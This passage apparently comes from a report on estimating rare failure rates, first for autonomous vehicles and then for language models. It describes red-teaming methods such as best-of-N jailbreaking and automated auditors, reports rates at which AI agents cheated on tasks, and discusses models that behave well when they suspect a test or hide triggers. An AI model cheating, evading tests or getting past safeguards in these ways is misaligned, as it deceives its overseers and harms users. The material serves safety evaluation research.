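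Simulations of a second vehicle, which steers by camera, ran about 15 times slower, so the team used only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs to learn a proposal and then compared 50,000 runs of each method. At the strictest threshold, importance sampling gave 59 ± 18 dangerous runs per million and naive sampling gave 113 ± 46. The importance sampling estimates were lower at all four thresholds, by 33% to 56%. O'Kelly and colleagues judge them better calibrated, and they may be, but under-coverage would produce the same pattern. Chance could too, since the naive estimate at the strictest threshold depends on about six dangerous runs, and all four comparisons use the same runs. It is hard to tell without a large baseline for this vehicle.

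### Traffic that turns adversarial at critical moments

O'Kelly and colleagues changed the whole run at once, so each of the 500 dimensions could add to the mismatch between the proposal and the original distribution. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, avoided most of this mismatch by changing the traffic only at rare dangerous moments, when one vehicle may make a hostile move, such as cutting in sharply. The rest of the time, the surrounding vehicles follow a model of natural driving.

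A run's importance weight is a product with one factor for each choice a surrounding vehicle makes. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle either changes lanes or picks one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking, so even a short drive can involve a thousand choices. The factor is exactly 1 whenever a vehicle drives naturally. Suppose that at one critical moment a human driver would cut in once in 10,000 times, and the test raises this to one in two. If the vehicle cuts in, the run's weight is 1/5,000, and if it doesn't, the weight is about 2. The hundreds of other choices add nothing to the variance because their factors are all 1.

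The difficulty is deciding when to intervene and how often. A criticality score selects the most dangerous surrounding vehicle and its most dangerous move, and a neural network sets the probability of that move. Training the network by ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) fails because almost everything that happens on a road is irrelevant to crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the rest, which removed 99.3% of time steps in one experiment. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on all the data made no progress.

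Training can itself introduce under-coverage. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on tests that its current policy generated, the tests produced more and more crashes, but the estimated crash rate was too low. Collecting the training data with a fixed policy solved the problem in their experiments.

They tested the method on 400-metre drives along a simulated two-lane highway. About 234 million naive runs gave a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per run. The adversarial traffic caused crashes in about 3 runs per thousand, and the reweighted estimate agreed with the naive one. This agreement is a real but imprecise check, because the naive runs would have produced only about 37 crashes, giving their estimate an error of around 16%. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, naive sampling needed 190 million runs and the adversarial traffic needed 91,000, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. On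 25 km trips the speed-up was about 940 times.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car on two tracks. The car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, was alone on the track, but the software received the positions of simulated vehicles and reacted to them as if they were real. The crash rate estimate reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They calculated that naive sampling would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track, over 100,000 times as many. Nobody could run that many track tests to check the estimate, and the reported precision does not rule out under-coverage.

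Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their estimate has the same expected value as naive sampling in the same simulated traffic. That traffic may still differ from real traffic. Their simulation covers moving vehicles and the shape of the road, but leaves out factors such as weather and roadworks.

To choose the dangerous moments in advance, the tester needs some idea of how the vehicle under test would react, which for a black box means using a stand-in driver model. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), Yang, Bai, Feng and colleagues showed that an earlier version of the method can underestimate the crash rate when the vehicle fails in situations the stand-in would handle safely, because the test rarely creates those situations. They reduce the risk by combining several stand-ins and adjusting the mixture as results come in,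 but this helps only if at least one stand-in shares the vehicle's weakness.

### Failures in a commercial truck

Vehicles that are close to commercial use should fail less often than Autoware, which makes their failures harder to find. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the driving software of Torc Robotics, a trucking company, in a simulated scenario where a truck and another vehicle converge in one lane. They added errors to the truck's perception of the other vehicle's position and did not alter the traffic. With random errors, the software had no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a simple driver model common in academic research crashed in 40% of runs. The software's failure probability could still be as high as about one in 670, at 95% confidence.

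They then tried two search methods. Adaptive Stress Testing trains an agent by reinforcement learning to choose the error at each moment. The agent receives a penalty if the run ends without a collision, and the penalty grows with the distance between the truck and the other vehicle. It also receives more reward for likely errors than for unlikely ones, which should lead it to the most probable way of causing a crash. Diffusion-based failure sampling generates whole sequences of errors with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It keeps the 30% of sequences that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on those, and repeats. This selection resembles the cross-entropy method's, but a diffusion model can represent several separate failure regions.

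After 1,000 training runs each, Adaptive Stress Testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs and diffusion-based sampling in 3.1%. The diffusion results are in some ways more informative, because the failures were more varied and came from errors about as likely as those in ordinary sampling. Adaptive Stress Testing had settled on essentially one pattern of errors, many of them very unlikely. In four of the diffusion model's nine collisions, the truck could not have stopped in time even with full braking. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

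Neither percentage is a failure probability, because Warner and colleagues do not reweight the results. Corso and colleagues would call this falsification. Warner and colleagues also sorted the failures from Adaptive Stress Testing into three typical patterns and replayed them. Each pattern caused collisions again, including in similar scenarios, so engineers have specific problems to fix.

A reweighted rate would also depend on an error model that nobody measured. Warner and colleagues assumed normally distributed errors that grow with distance, and treated this as an upper limit on the error of any acceptable sensor. Their reasoning that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe seems doubtful for errors that persist. The collisions require the truck's perceived position of the other vehicle to stay too far left for some time. That is extremely unlikely if each moment's error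 is an independent draw, but a badly aligned sensor could be wrong in the same direction all day, even if each error is small.

### How realistic the simulated traffic is

The same objection applies to every crash rate in this section. Importance sampling can reduce the sampling error almost as far as the auditor wants, but the estimate is only as good as the traffic model and the simulator. It depends most on how often the model has people do dangerous things and what they do next, which is the part of the model with the least data behind it. Suppose a model has drivers swerving without warning once in 100,000 miles when the true figure is once in 10,000. The estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be ten times too low, however many runs the auditor makes. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most useful when the traffic model is accurate. They argue that it can find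 dangerous scenarios even when the model is wrong, but this doesn't make the estimated crash rate any more accurate.

A traffic model can be calibrated against crash statistics. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, point out that traffic learned from recorded driving may have the wrong crash rate, because the recordings contain so few crashes. They therefore add human error by giving every simulated driver a small chance, at each moment, of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then scale the probabilities of different errors up or down until the mix of crash types in simulation, such as rear-end and head-on collisions, resembles the real mix.

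To find the right scaling, Liu and colleagues assume that the crash rate from each kind of error is proportional to how often the error occurs. If drivers are distracted twice as often, for example, distraction causes twice as many crashes. This does not hold for crashes that need two distracted drivers, which would become about four times as common. Liu and colleagues say that proportionality holds only locally, so they keep each new value between half and double the current one, run the simulation again, and repeat until the results settle.

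The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The calibration adjusts the model to fit real crash data, so this close match is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it would otherwise be. Many combinations of errors could produce the same totals, and some may be more dangerous to a self-driving car than others. The records also describe crashes between human drivers, and a self-driving car that brakes earlier or waits longer than people expect may cause mistakes that the records don't contain.

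In this calibrated traffic, Autoware had 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier paper on the same simulation platform, *TeraSim* (2025), reported 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware, about 2,000 times the human rate. The human benchmark, which was 1.86 crashes per million miles in the earlier paper, accounts for more of the change in the ratio than the Autoware estimate does, and readers can't see this if an auditor reports only the ratio.

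Autoware is also an easy case. At 3 crashes per thousand miles, naive sampling could measure the rate to within 10% in about 33,000 simulated miles. The result shows that the whole procedure works on a system that drives poorly. The developers also fixed at least one fault that Liu and colleagues reported, in which Autoware sometimes got stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular angle. But a safe vehicle is a much harder test of the estimator, because its remaining failures are more likely to be ones that a stand-in driver does not share. Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving as the stand-in, so Yang and colleagues' warning applies here too.

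Both Autoware estimates exclude crashes caused by failing to see something, because the simulator gave the software the true position of every vehicle. Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware the true positions when it drove a real car among simulated vehicles on a test track. They saw a similar variety of crashes there, which is some reassurance about how the simulator handles the car's own movements. They name the realism of sensors and human behaviour as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

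Crash records can also make the last seconds before a simulated impact more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that in two existing crash generators, the other car mostly accelerates into the collision, whereas real drivers usually brake. A simulator with that flaw would tend to overstate the crash rate, because the other driver doesn't try to avoid the crash. The paper's system, CrashSim, takes an ordinary recorded traffic scene, looks up a similar real crash, and uses that crash's timing and relative motion to guide the simulated vehicles.

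In real crashes, emergency braking or swerving takes up about 32% of the sequence. In CrashSim it takes up 22%, compared with 12% when CrashSim doesn't use crash records, so the records close half of the gap with real crashes. Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build a set of over 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five driving programs on it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the programs' scores differed by 0.08 on ordinary recorded traffic and by 0.58 on the crash set. The larger difference makes the crash set good for comparing programs, but the set doesn't provide a crash rate because its cases have no importance weights. CrashSim could still supply more realistic behaviour to an estimator that uses such weights.

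The most convincing check would be to predict the crash rate of a vehicle with a long road record and compare the prediction with that record. Waymo's roughly 185 injury crashes would be enough to expose an error of about 20% in a predicted injury crash rate. Liu and colleagues instead tested Autoware because it is open to researchers, and they acknowledge that it may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's. Even a successful comparison would validate the simulator mainly for more common crashes. The road record is still too short to test predictions of fatal crash rates well, and fatal crashes are where simulation is most needed.

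Practitioners who test these vehicles have similar doubts. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) had 21 practitioners at a large carmaker assess 17 research papers on testing. One of the papers used splitting to estimate failure probabilities. The practitioners said they already use similar techniques, and named high-dimensional scenarios as a key limitation. Even simple traffic situations need many parameters, and the practitioners found it unclear which ones the published studies include and how the studies handle so many. When a smaller group rated 12 open problems for importance and urgency, the credibility of simulators ranked third, at 4.2 out of 5.

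The top two problems, at 4.4, both concerned end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. These systems have no separate perception module to bypass, so estimating their crash rate requires simulating what the cameras would see as well as what other drivers would do. This adds many more dimensions and another model that could be wrong.

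## Adversarial search and when its findings give a failure rate

A simulated crash rate depends on a traffic model, which supplies the input distribution. Developers of chatbots and AI agents rarely have a comparable model of what users will ask, so they rely heavily on red-teaming, where testers choose cases they expect to cause trouble. In effect, a red team samples from a proposal distribution that gives high probability to inputs that might cause failures and very little to the ordinary requests that make up most real use. But the results usually lack importance weights, so nobody can convert them into a failure probability.

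### People, language models and optimisers

The security company Gray Swan runs public red-teaming contests, called the Arena, in which large crowds try to break AI models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for tactics that work against models from leading companies. Contestants have a strong incentive to try whatever seems most likely to succeed and drop whatever doesn't, so the sample is deliberately skewed toward attacks they expect to work.

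Language models can do the same job. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues had one model write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, used a classifier to check the answers, and collected tens of thousands of offensive replies. More recent tools use agents that carry on a whole conversation. Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, gives an auditor model a written description of a situation to explore. The auditor plays the user, invents the results of any tools the target model calls, and can rewind the conversation to try a different message. A judge model then scores the transcript. If 4 out of 200 such conversations end in a clear violation, the 2% rate is specific to this auditor with these instructions, and a more effective auditor would get a higher figure from the same target.

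If a program can score how well a run went, an optimiser can search for failures without a language model. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* optimised the layout of 3D mazes and found simple ones in which agents never reached the goal, although these agents navigate 3D mazes about as well as people do on average. DeepMind (2019) describes two ways to run such a search. One changes the situation by trial and error to minimise the agent's expected reward. The other trains a second network to predict which situations will cause failures, then tests the agent on those.

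### From a find to a rate

Finding one maze that the agent fails to solve proves that the agent can't solve every maze. It also gives a lower bound on the failure probability F. Since F is the sum of p(x) over all failing inputs, it is at least the sum over the failing inputs found so far. If the valve AI wrongly approves a particular request, and that request makes up one in 2 million of the requests operators send, F is at least one in 2 million.

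For text, this floor is almost always too low to be useful. If each word in a 100-word prompt has a one in 50 chance of following the words before it, the whole prompt has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. Finding a million different prompts like this that trigger the harmful behaviour would raise the floor to only about 10⁻¹⁶⁴, even if the behaviour were quite common across the prompts nobody tried.

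To estimate F, the auditor needs the importance weight p(x)/q(x) of each input. This means computing the input's probability under the original distribution and under the search process, or at least the ratio of the two. In human red-teaming, nobody can calculate how likely a contestant was to type a certain prompt, or how likely an ordinary user is to type it. Contestants also learn from each refusal, so q changes from one message to the next.

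AI red-teamers look more promising, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the prompt. But many AI attackers now write out a plan before the prompt, so q(x) is a sum over all the plans that could lead to the same prompt, which are too many to count. Testers also tend to keep only the promising prompts, which changes q again. The auditor still needs p(x) as well. The Alignment Research Center suggests using the output of a separate generative model as the input distribution, which would supply a p(x). But if the auditor fits that model to user logs, the model is likely to be least accurate about rare requests, which may be where the failures are.

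Long prompts can require a very large number of draws even when both probabilities are available. Suppose prompts run to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the red-teamer's wording diverges from that of the real requests that cause failures by 0.1 per token. The total divergence is then 20, and by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule the auditor would need roughly e²⁰ draws, or about 500 million.

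An optimiser that always moves to the best-scoring option has no useful q either, because it is designed to end up at one input. The Alignment Research Center avoided this problem by turning a red-teaming method into a random walk with a known long-run distribution. The resulting method is called Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling.

Filtering is a simpler way to skew the cases and keep the weights. The auditor draws candidates from the input distribution, or takes them from a log of real requests, and has a program give each one a danger score s(x) between 0 and 1. The auditor then keeps each candidate with probability s(x) and runs the system only on those. The proposal is

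q(x) = p(x) · s(x) / Z,

where Z is the average score over all candidates, so the weight p(x)/q(x) is simply Z/s(x). The unknown p(x) has cancelled out. A log will therefore do, even though nobody could write down a formula for the distribution behind it. The log must be long enough to contain some dangerous cases, and the scoring program must recognise them.

### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

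Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind worked on that last requirement in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). They tested agents trained by reinforcement learning to control a simulated humanoid and to drive a simulated car. A well-trained agent provides hardly any failures from which a program could learn to predict more, but versions from partway through training fail often, and the developers already have the data from those runs. The team trained a neural network on these earlier failures to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, and used its predictions to choose starting conditions for testing the final agent.

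The agents' behaviour is partly random, so the same starting condition can lead to a fall in one run and not in the next. Because of this, the estimate varies least when the proposal q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the chance of failure from starting condition x. A condition 100 times as likely as another to lead to a failure should therefore be sampled only 10 times as often, relative to its natural frequency.

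In a made-up example, one starting pose in 1,000 is awkward, and the final agent falls from 1% of awkward poses and never from the others. The failure probability is then one in 100,000, and naive sampling needs 10 million runs to measure it to within 10%. A predictor that recognises awkward poses could screen 10 million random poses without running the agent and select about 10,000 for testing. Running the agent from those 10,000 poses would produce about 100 falls, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and give an equally precise estimate.

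In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, naive sampling sometimes missed failures entirely, even with as much computing power as the agent's training had used. They found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than standard testing would have, in minutes to hours rather than days.

The speed-up depends on different versions of an agent failing in similar situations. Suppose that late in training the agent in the example learns a faster walk, which makes it trip from one in 50,000 ordinary poses. No earlier version tripped from those poses, so the predictor rates them as safe. The true failure probability is now about three in 100,000, but a test on awkward poses alone would still give an estimate of one in 100,000. Adding 1,000 ordinary poses to the test would give only a 2% chance of seeing any of the new falls. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of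 under-coverage with stand-in drivers.

The assumption seems reasonable for two versions from late in the same training run, but much less so if the developer changed the training method between them. An auditor can partly check it by training the predictor on the first few versions and testing whether it predicts the failures of a later version that still fails fairly often. The check is weaker evidence about the final version, because the failures that remain there are the ones training did not remove.

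### When the search finds nothing

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. FAR.AI reliably got such help from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The result for the last two models is stronger evidence that they have no weakness if the search was likely to find one that existed. Call that chance d. If a weakness seemed 50% likely before the search, a failed search should lower that to 17% when d = 80%, but only to 44% when d = 20%. FAR.AI tested all four models under identical conditions, so its success against two of them shows that the search can find some weaknesses. That success doesn't give a value for d, because a better-protected model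 may have different kinds of weaknesses. Auditors could estimate d by planting weaknesses in a model and counting how many the red team finds, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones.

The bootstrap, a common way to calculate an error range, can make a failed search look more conclusive than it is. It resamples the observed results many times and measures how much their average varies. If an attack has never succeeded, every resample consists entirely of failed attempts, so the range is 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks on language models, notes this problem in its own results and reports the exact 95% upper limit of 3.6% instead.

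In 2024, Mark Xu set out the Alignment Research Center's proposal to treat the red team as an input distribution, which lets auditors interpret a failed search more exactly. They estimate r, the probability that an input from the red team causes a catastrophe. If a red team has made 10,000 independent attempts without success, the rule of three gives r an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000. Outside attackers who used the same methods and made 10 million attempts could still succeed up to about 3,000 times.

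Treating the red team as the input distribution also makes the missing p(x) easier to supply, at least for automated red teams. Xu describes such a team as a function that turns random noise into inputs. The auditor knows the distribution of the noise because the auditor's computer generates it. Importance sampling or splitting could work on the noise, without adding up the probabilities of all the plans that lead to the same prompt. This would still be hard, because the noise is very high-dimensional and the auditor needs a score that shows when an attack is getting closer to success.

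Xu argues that a harmful model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally. Those mistakes might be too rare for the red team to see, but they would make r much higher than for a harmless model, because catastrophic actions are too complicated to happen by accident. Even a rough estimate of r could then distinguish the two models. The argument requires a failure detector that recognises at least some of the harmful actions, and a way to estimate r without having seen a failure.

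It also requires the red team to have some chance of producing the input that triggers the failure. In Xu's example, a model might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve one day. The red team can't produce the solution, so r is effectively zero even though the model is dangerous. Such hidden triggers are a problem for every method based on sampling. Ordinary attackers matter too, since defences that pass a fixed set of tests can still fail against people who adapt their attacks to those defences.

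### How success grows with the number of attempts

Attackers can usually try again, and the success rate for single attempts can't show how much they gain by doing so. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success on every harmful request, 100 attempts at each will succeed on about 63% of requests. If 1% of requests succeed every time and the rest never do, 100 attempts at each will still succeed on only 1%. The single-attempt success rate is 1% in both cases.

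*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) showed that the gain can be large even when the attempts differ only in trivial random changes to the text. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) compared that method with two more sophisticated ones, using 159 harmful requests. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, random changes succeeded on fewer requests than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks, after one attempt, but on more requests after 15. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded, according to one of the study's two judges.

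| Attack on GPT-4.1-mini | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 66.9% | 75.2% |
| Random changes | 83.3% | 92.6% |

Five times as many attempts reduced the share of requests that had not yet succeeded by a quarter for ADV-LLM, and by more than half for random changes. Feng, Liu and colleagues explain such differences by how the chance of success varies between requests. They describe this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If it fits, the share of requests that never succeed in N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many requests have a tiny chance of success. A test with n attempts per request can then predict the result for a larger number N:

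unbroken share after N attempts ≈ (unbroken share after n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

With 100 attempts per request, the formula predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method had an average error of 12 points. It uses each request's observed success rate as the true rate, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

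The beta distribution doesn't fit every attack. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, some requests succeeded on almost every attempt, others succeeded rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts. The fit was still poor after the researchers added a separate group of requests with no chance of success. If the chance for that group were one in 5,000 instead of zero, 10,000 attempts at each request would succeed on about 86% of the group, but 100 attempts can hardly distinguish the two cases.

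The measured failure rate also depends on the counting rule. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the usual rule, which counts a request as broken if any of k attempts succeeds, with a strict rule that requires all k to succeed. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and k = 10, the usual rule gives 99.9% and the strict rule gives 0.1%. The usual rule suits cases where an attacker needs only one harmful answer, while the strict rule measures how dependable an attack is.

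Repeated attempts also give the failure detector more chances to be wrong. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one in 63% of runs of 100 harmless answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers repeated the same requests unchanged. The success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and about 42% when the researchers read the answers informally themselves. Repetition alone did seem to draw out harmful answers, but for only about half as many requests as the refusal-phrase check suggested.

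### Rates and attack success on a public tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports failure rates both with and without an attacker. Its cheating benchmark puts AI agents in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which they cheat. Its chemical and biological misuse benchmarks measure how often attacks get past a model's safeguards. The tracker also lists results from the Gray Swan Arena.

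| Figure | Cases behind it | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% | 25 scenarios, averaged | Failure rate on a stated set of tasks |
| Chemical safeguards break 1.4% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra, 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon | One attempt at a time with jailbreak attacks | Success rate of an attacker |
| 2.8% of attempts succeed in a single Arena contest | 5.7 million messages from 4,508 people to 26 models | Success rate of a crowd of attackers |
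| 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts succeed, depending on the model | A contest in November 2026 with 24 models | Success rate of a crowd of attackers |

Only the cheating figures are failure rates under a stated distribution, which weights every scenario equally. That distribution is specific to the test, and users may give agents tasks like these rarely or often. An average of 0.8% could also mean that the agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The relevant rate for someone whose work resembles that scenario would then be 20%.

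The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating on a different set of tasks, its tests of hacking ability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 475 runs each. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the two models may well cheat equally often. AISI counts as cheating any action that goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, and a narrower definition would lower both rates. AISI also found that the models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them would be a poor substitute for such a definition.

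The 2.8% success rate from a single Arena contest depends heavily on who took part. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 contestants, about a quarter, broke a model, and they did so 157,308 times. If those people sent half of all the messages, their success rate was about 5.5%. If the unsuccessful contestants had given up sooner, the overall rate would have been higher for the same models.

Comparisons between models in the same contest are more informative. Gray Swan hides the models' names, so contestants can't choose targets by reputation. Over so many attempts, a range from 0.3% to 11.4% is also too wide to be explained by chance. But to estimate how many harmful answers one of these models gives in a day, an auditor would have to know how many of its users attack it, how often they try, and how their skill compares with that of people competing for prize money.

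## Estimating how often random inputs make a language model give a rare output

Wu and Hilton defined the input distributions themselves, so they knew the probability of each prompt. This let them test four ways of estimating how often random inputs make a small language model give one particular output.

### A benchmark with known answers

The models are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a string of tokens and gives each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary a score called a logit. At temperature zero, it outputs the token with the highest logit. "Failure" in this benchmark means only that the model outputs a chosen target token, so the failure detector is never wrong.

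Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions. One produces strings of random hexadecimal characters, and others draw tokens at the frequencies found in Python code, English or Spanish. Some distributions add a fixed part, such as a final colon. Each remaining token is drawn independently, so an input's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Independent draws also make the inputs gibberish. For example, the English distribution produces ordinary English words in random order.

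To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. For each model and distribution, they then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could call the model about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With that many calls, naive sampling would produce less than one hit on average, even for the most common target.

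### Searching for inputs that produce the token

Two of the methods are importance samplers. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling changes the odds of each token separately. For every position in the input, it uses the gradient of the target's logit to estimate how much each possible token there would raise that logit. It then draws the token at position i from the proposal

qᵢ(token) ∝ pᵢ(token) · exp(sᵢ(token)/T).

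Here pᵢ is the token's original probability, sᵢ is its average estimated effect on the target's logit, and T controls how strongly the method favours tokens that raise that logit. The estimated effects and the sampled inputs depend on each other, so the method refines them in turn over many rounds.

The importance weights are easy to calculate because the token positions are independent, but that independence also prevents the method from representing combinations of tokens. Suppose the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens match. Changing the odds at each position separately does little to make matches common, unless the method concentrates on one matching pair and samples the others too rarely.

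Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling scores the input as a whole, with the proposal

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(target's logit on x / T).

Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through inputs:

1. Pick a random position in the current input.
2. Use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the target's logit, and draw one, favouring those tokens and ones that are common under p.
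3. Accept or reject the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, so that in the long run the walk visits inputs in proportion to q.
4. Discard the early steps, then calculate the usual importance sampling estimate from the remaining inputs.

Either sampler gives an estimate of zero if none of the inputs it draws produces the target, however many it draws.

### Recombining activations

The other two methods extrapolate from typical to rare values of the activations, the numbers a network computes internally. They don't need an input that produces the rare output. This could matter for something like a cryptographic hash function, where nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, even though the probability of that output is easy to state.

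Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the 512 activations from which the model calculates its logits. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the 512 activations for each.
2. Rescale them so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out, which statisticians call whitening.
3. Find the smallest set of whitened activations, measured as the length of a vector, that makes the model output the target. Use the direction of that vector.
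4. Split each recorded vector into a part a along this direction and a part b containing everything else.
5. Pair every a with every b, and report the fraction of the n² combinations that produce the target.

If a and b are independent, each combination is as plausible as a real activation, and 65,536 model calls yield about 4.3 billion synthetic samples. For any given b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the method can sort the a's once and count how many fall inside each interval, instead of checking every combination.

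Suppose the target appears only when a is unusually large and b is unusual in some way, and each of these happens independently for one input in 10,000. The true probability is then 10⁻⁸. A run of 65,536 inputs would contain about 6.5 inputs with each feature, but almost certainly none with both. Pairing every a with every b gives about 43 hits among the 4.3 billion combinations, for an estimate of 10⁻⁸. The estimate's relative error is about 55%, larger than it would be with 43 independent hits, because the hits come from only six or seven values of each part.

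The example also shows why the direction matters. If all the rarity were in a, so that a had to take a value seen once in 100 million inputs, the sample would contain no such value and pairing could not create one. Wu and Hilton therefore chose a direction they hoped would divide the rarity roughly equally. Wu (2025) notes in his undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, that splitting the activations into k parts would give nᵏ combinations, although the sorting shortcut works only for a split like this one.

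QLD's main weakness is its assumption of independence. Whitening removes correlation, but two uncorrelated quantities can still tend to be extreme together, or never be extreme together. In the example, QLD would give an estimate of about 10⁻⁸ even if the same rare word caused both features, which could make the true probability as high as 10⁻⁴, or if the features never occurred together, which would make it zero.

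The fourth method, Gaussian Logit Difference, is a simple baseline. It records how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on each random input, fits a normal distribution to those gaps, and uses that distribution to calculate how often the gap should be zero or less.

### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

To rank the methods, Wu and Hilton needed to score estimates of probabilities that span four orders of magnitude, and the obvious scores work badly. Squared error, for example, depends almost entirely on the most common targets. If the true value is 10⁻⁹, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but its squared error is only about 10⁻¹². If the true value is 10⁻⁵, an estimate that is 20% too high has a larger squared error, 4 × 10⁻¹².

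Squaring the relative error (the error divided by the true value) causes a different problem. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that the penalty for an underestimate can then never exceed 1, while the penalty is 81 for a tenfold overestimate and 9,801 for a hundredfold one. A method that always estimates zero would score 1 and seem reasonably accurate. The average penalty can also depend on a few enormous overestimates that a limited number of test runs may not include.

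Squaring the error in the logarithm treats all orders of magnitude alike, but it favors estimates that are too low when the probability is uncertain. Suppose the evidence makes a failure probability equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The expected number of failures in a billion uses is then about 5,000, or a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per use. The estimate that minimizes the expected squared log error is 10⁻⁷, which is fifty times lower.

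Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln r − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so a tenfold underestimate gives the same loss at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. It is also a proper scoring rule, so a method minimizes its average loss by reporting the value it actually expects, which is 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the example above. The loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives 1.4. For a factor of 1,000, the losses are about 992 and 5.9.

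The loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, and several of the methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore corrected each estimate x to axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimize the loss, and scored each target with a correction fitted to the other targets.

After this correction, both importance samplers beat QLD on average, and QLD beat the Gaussian baseline. The Gaussian baseline barely beat assigning every token the same well-chosen constant, which is how Wu and Hilton represented naive sampling. The token-gradient sampler did better on the smaller models and Metropolis–Hastings on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Among the input distributions, Metropolis–Hastings did better on hexadecimal strings and the token-gradient sampler did much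 better on Spanish.

### Scoring without the true answers

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the correction uses the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. The objection matters most for estimates of zero, because the correction replaces each one with b, a value tuned on the true probabilities of similar tokens. A sampler that found nothing is therefore scored on a sensible estimate that it didn't produce.

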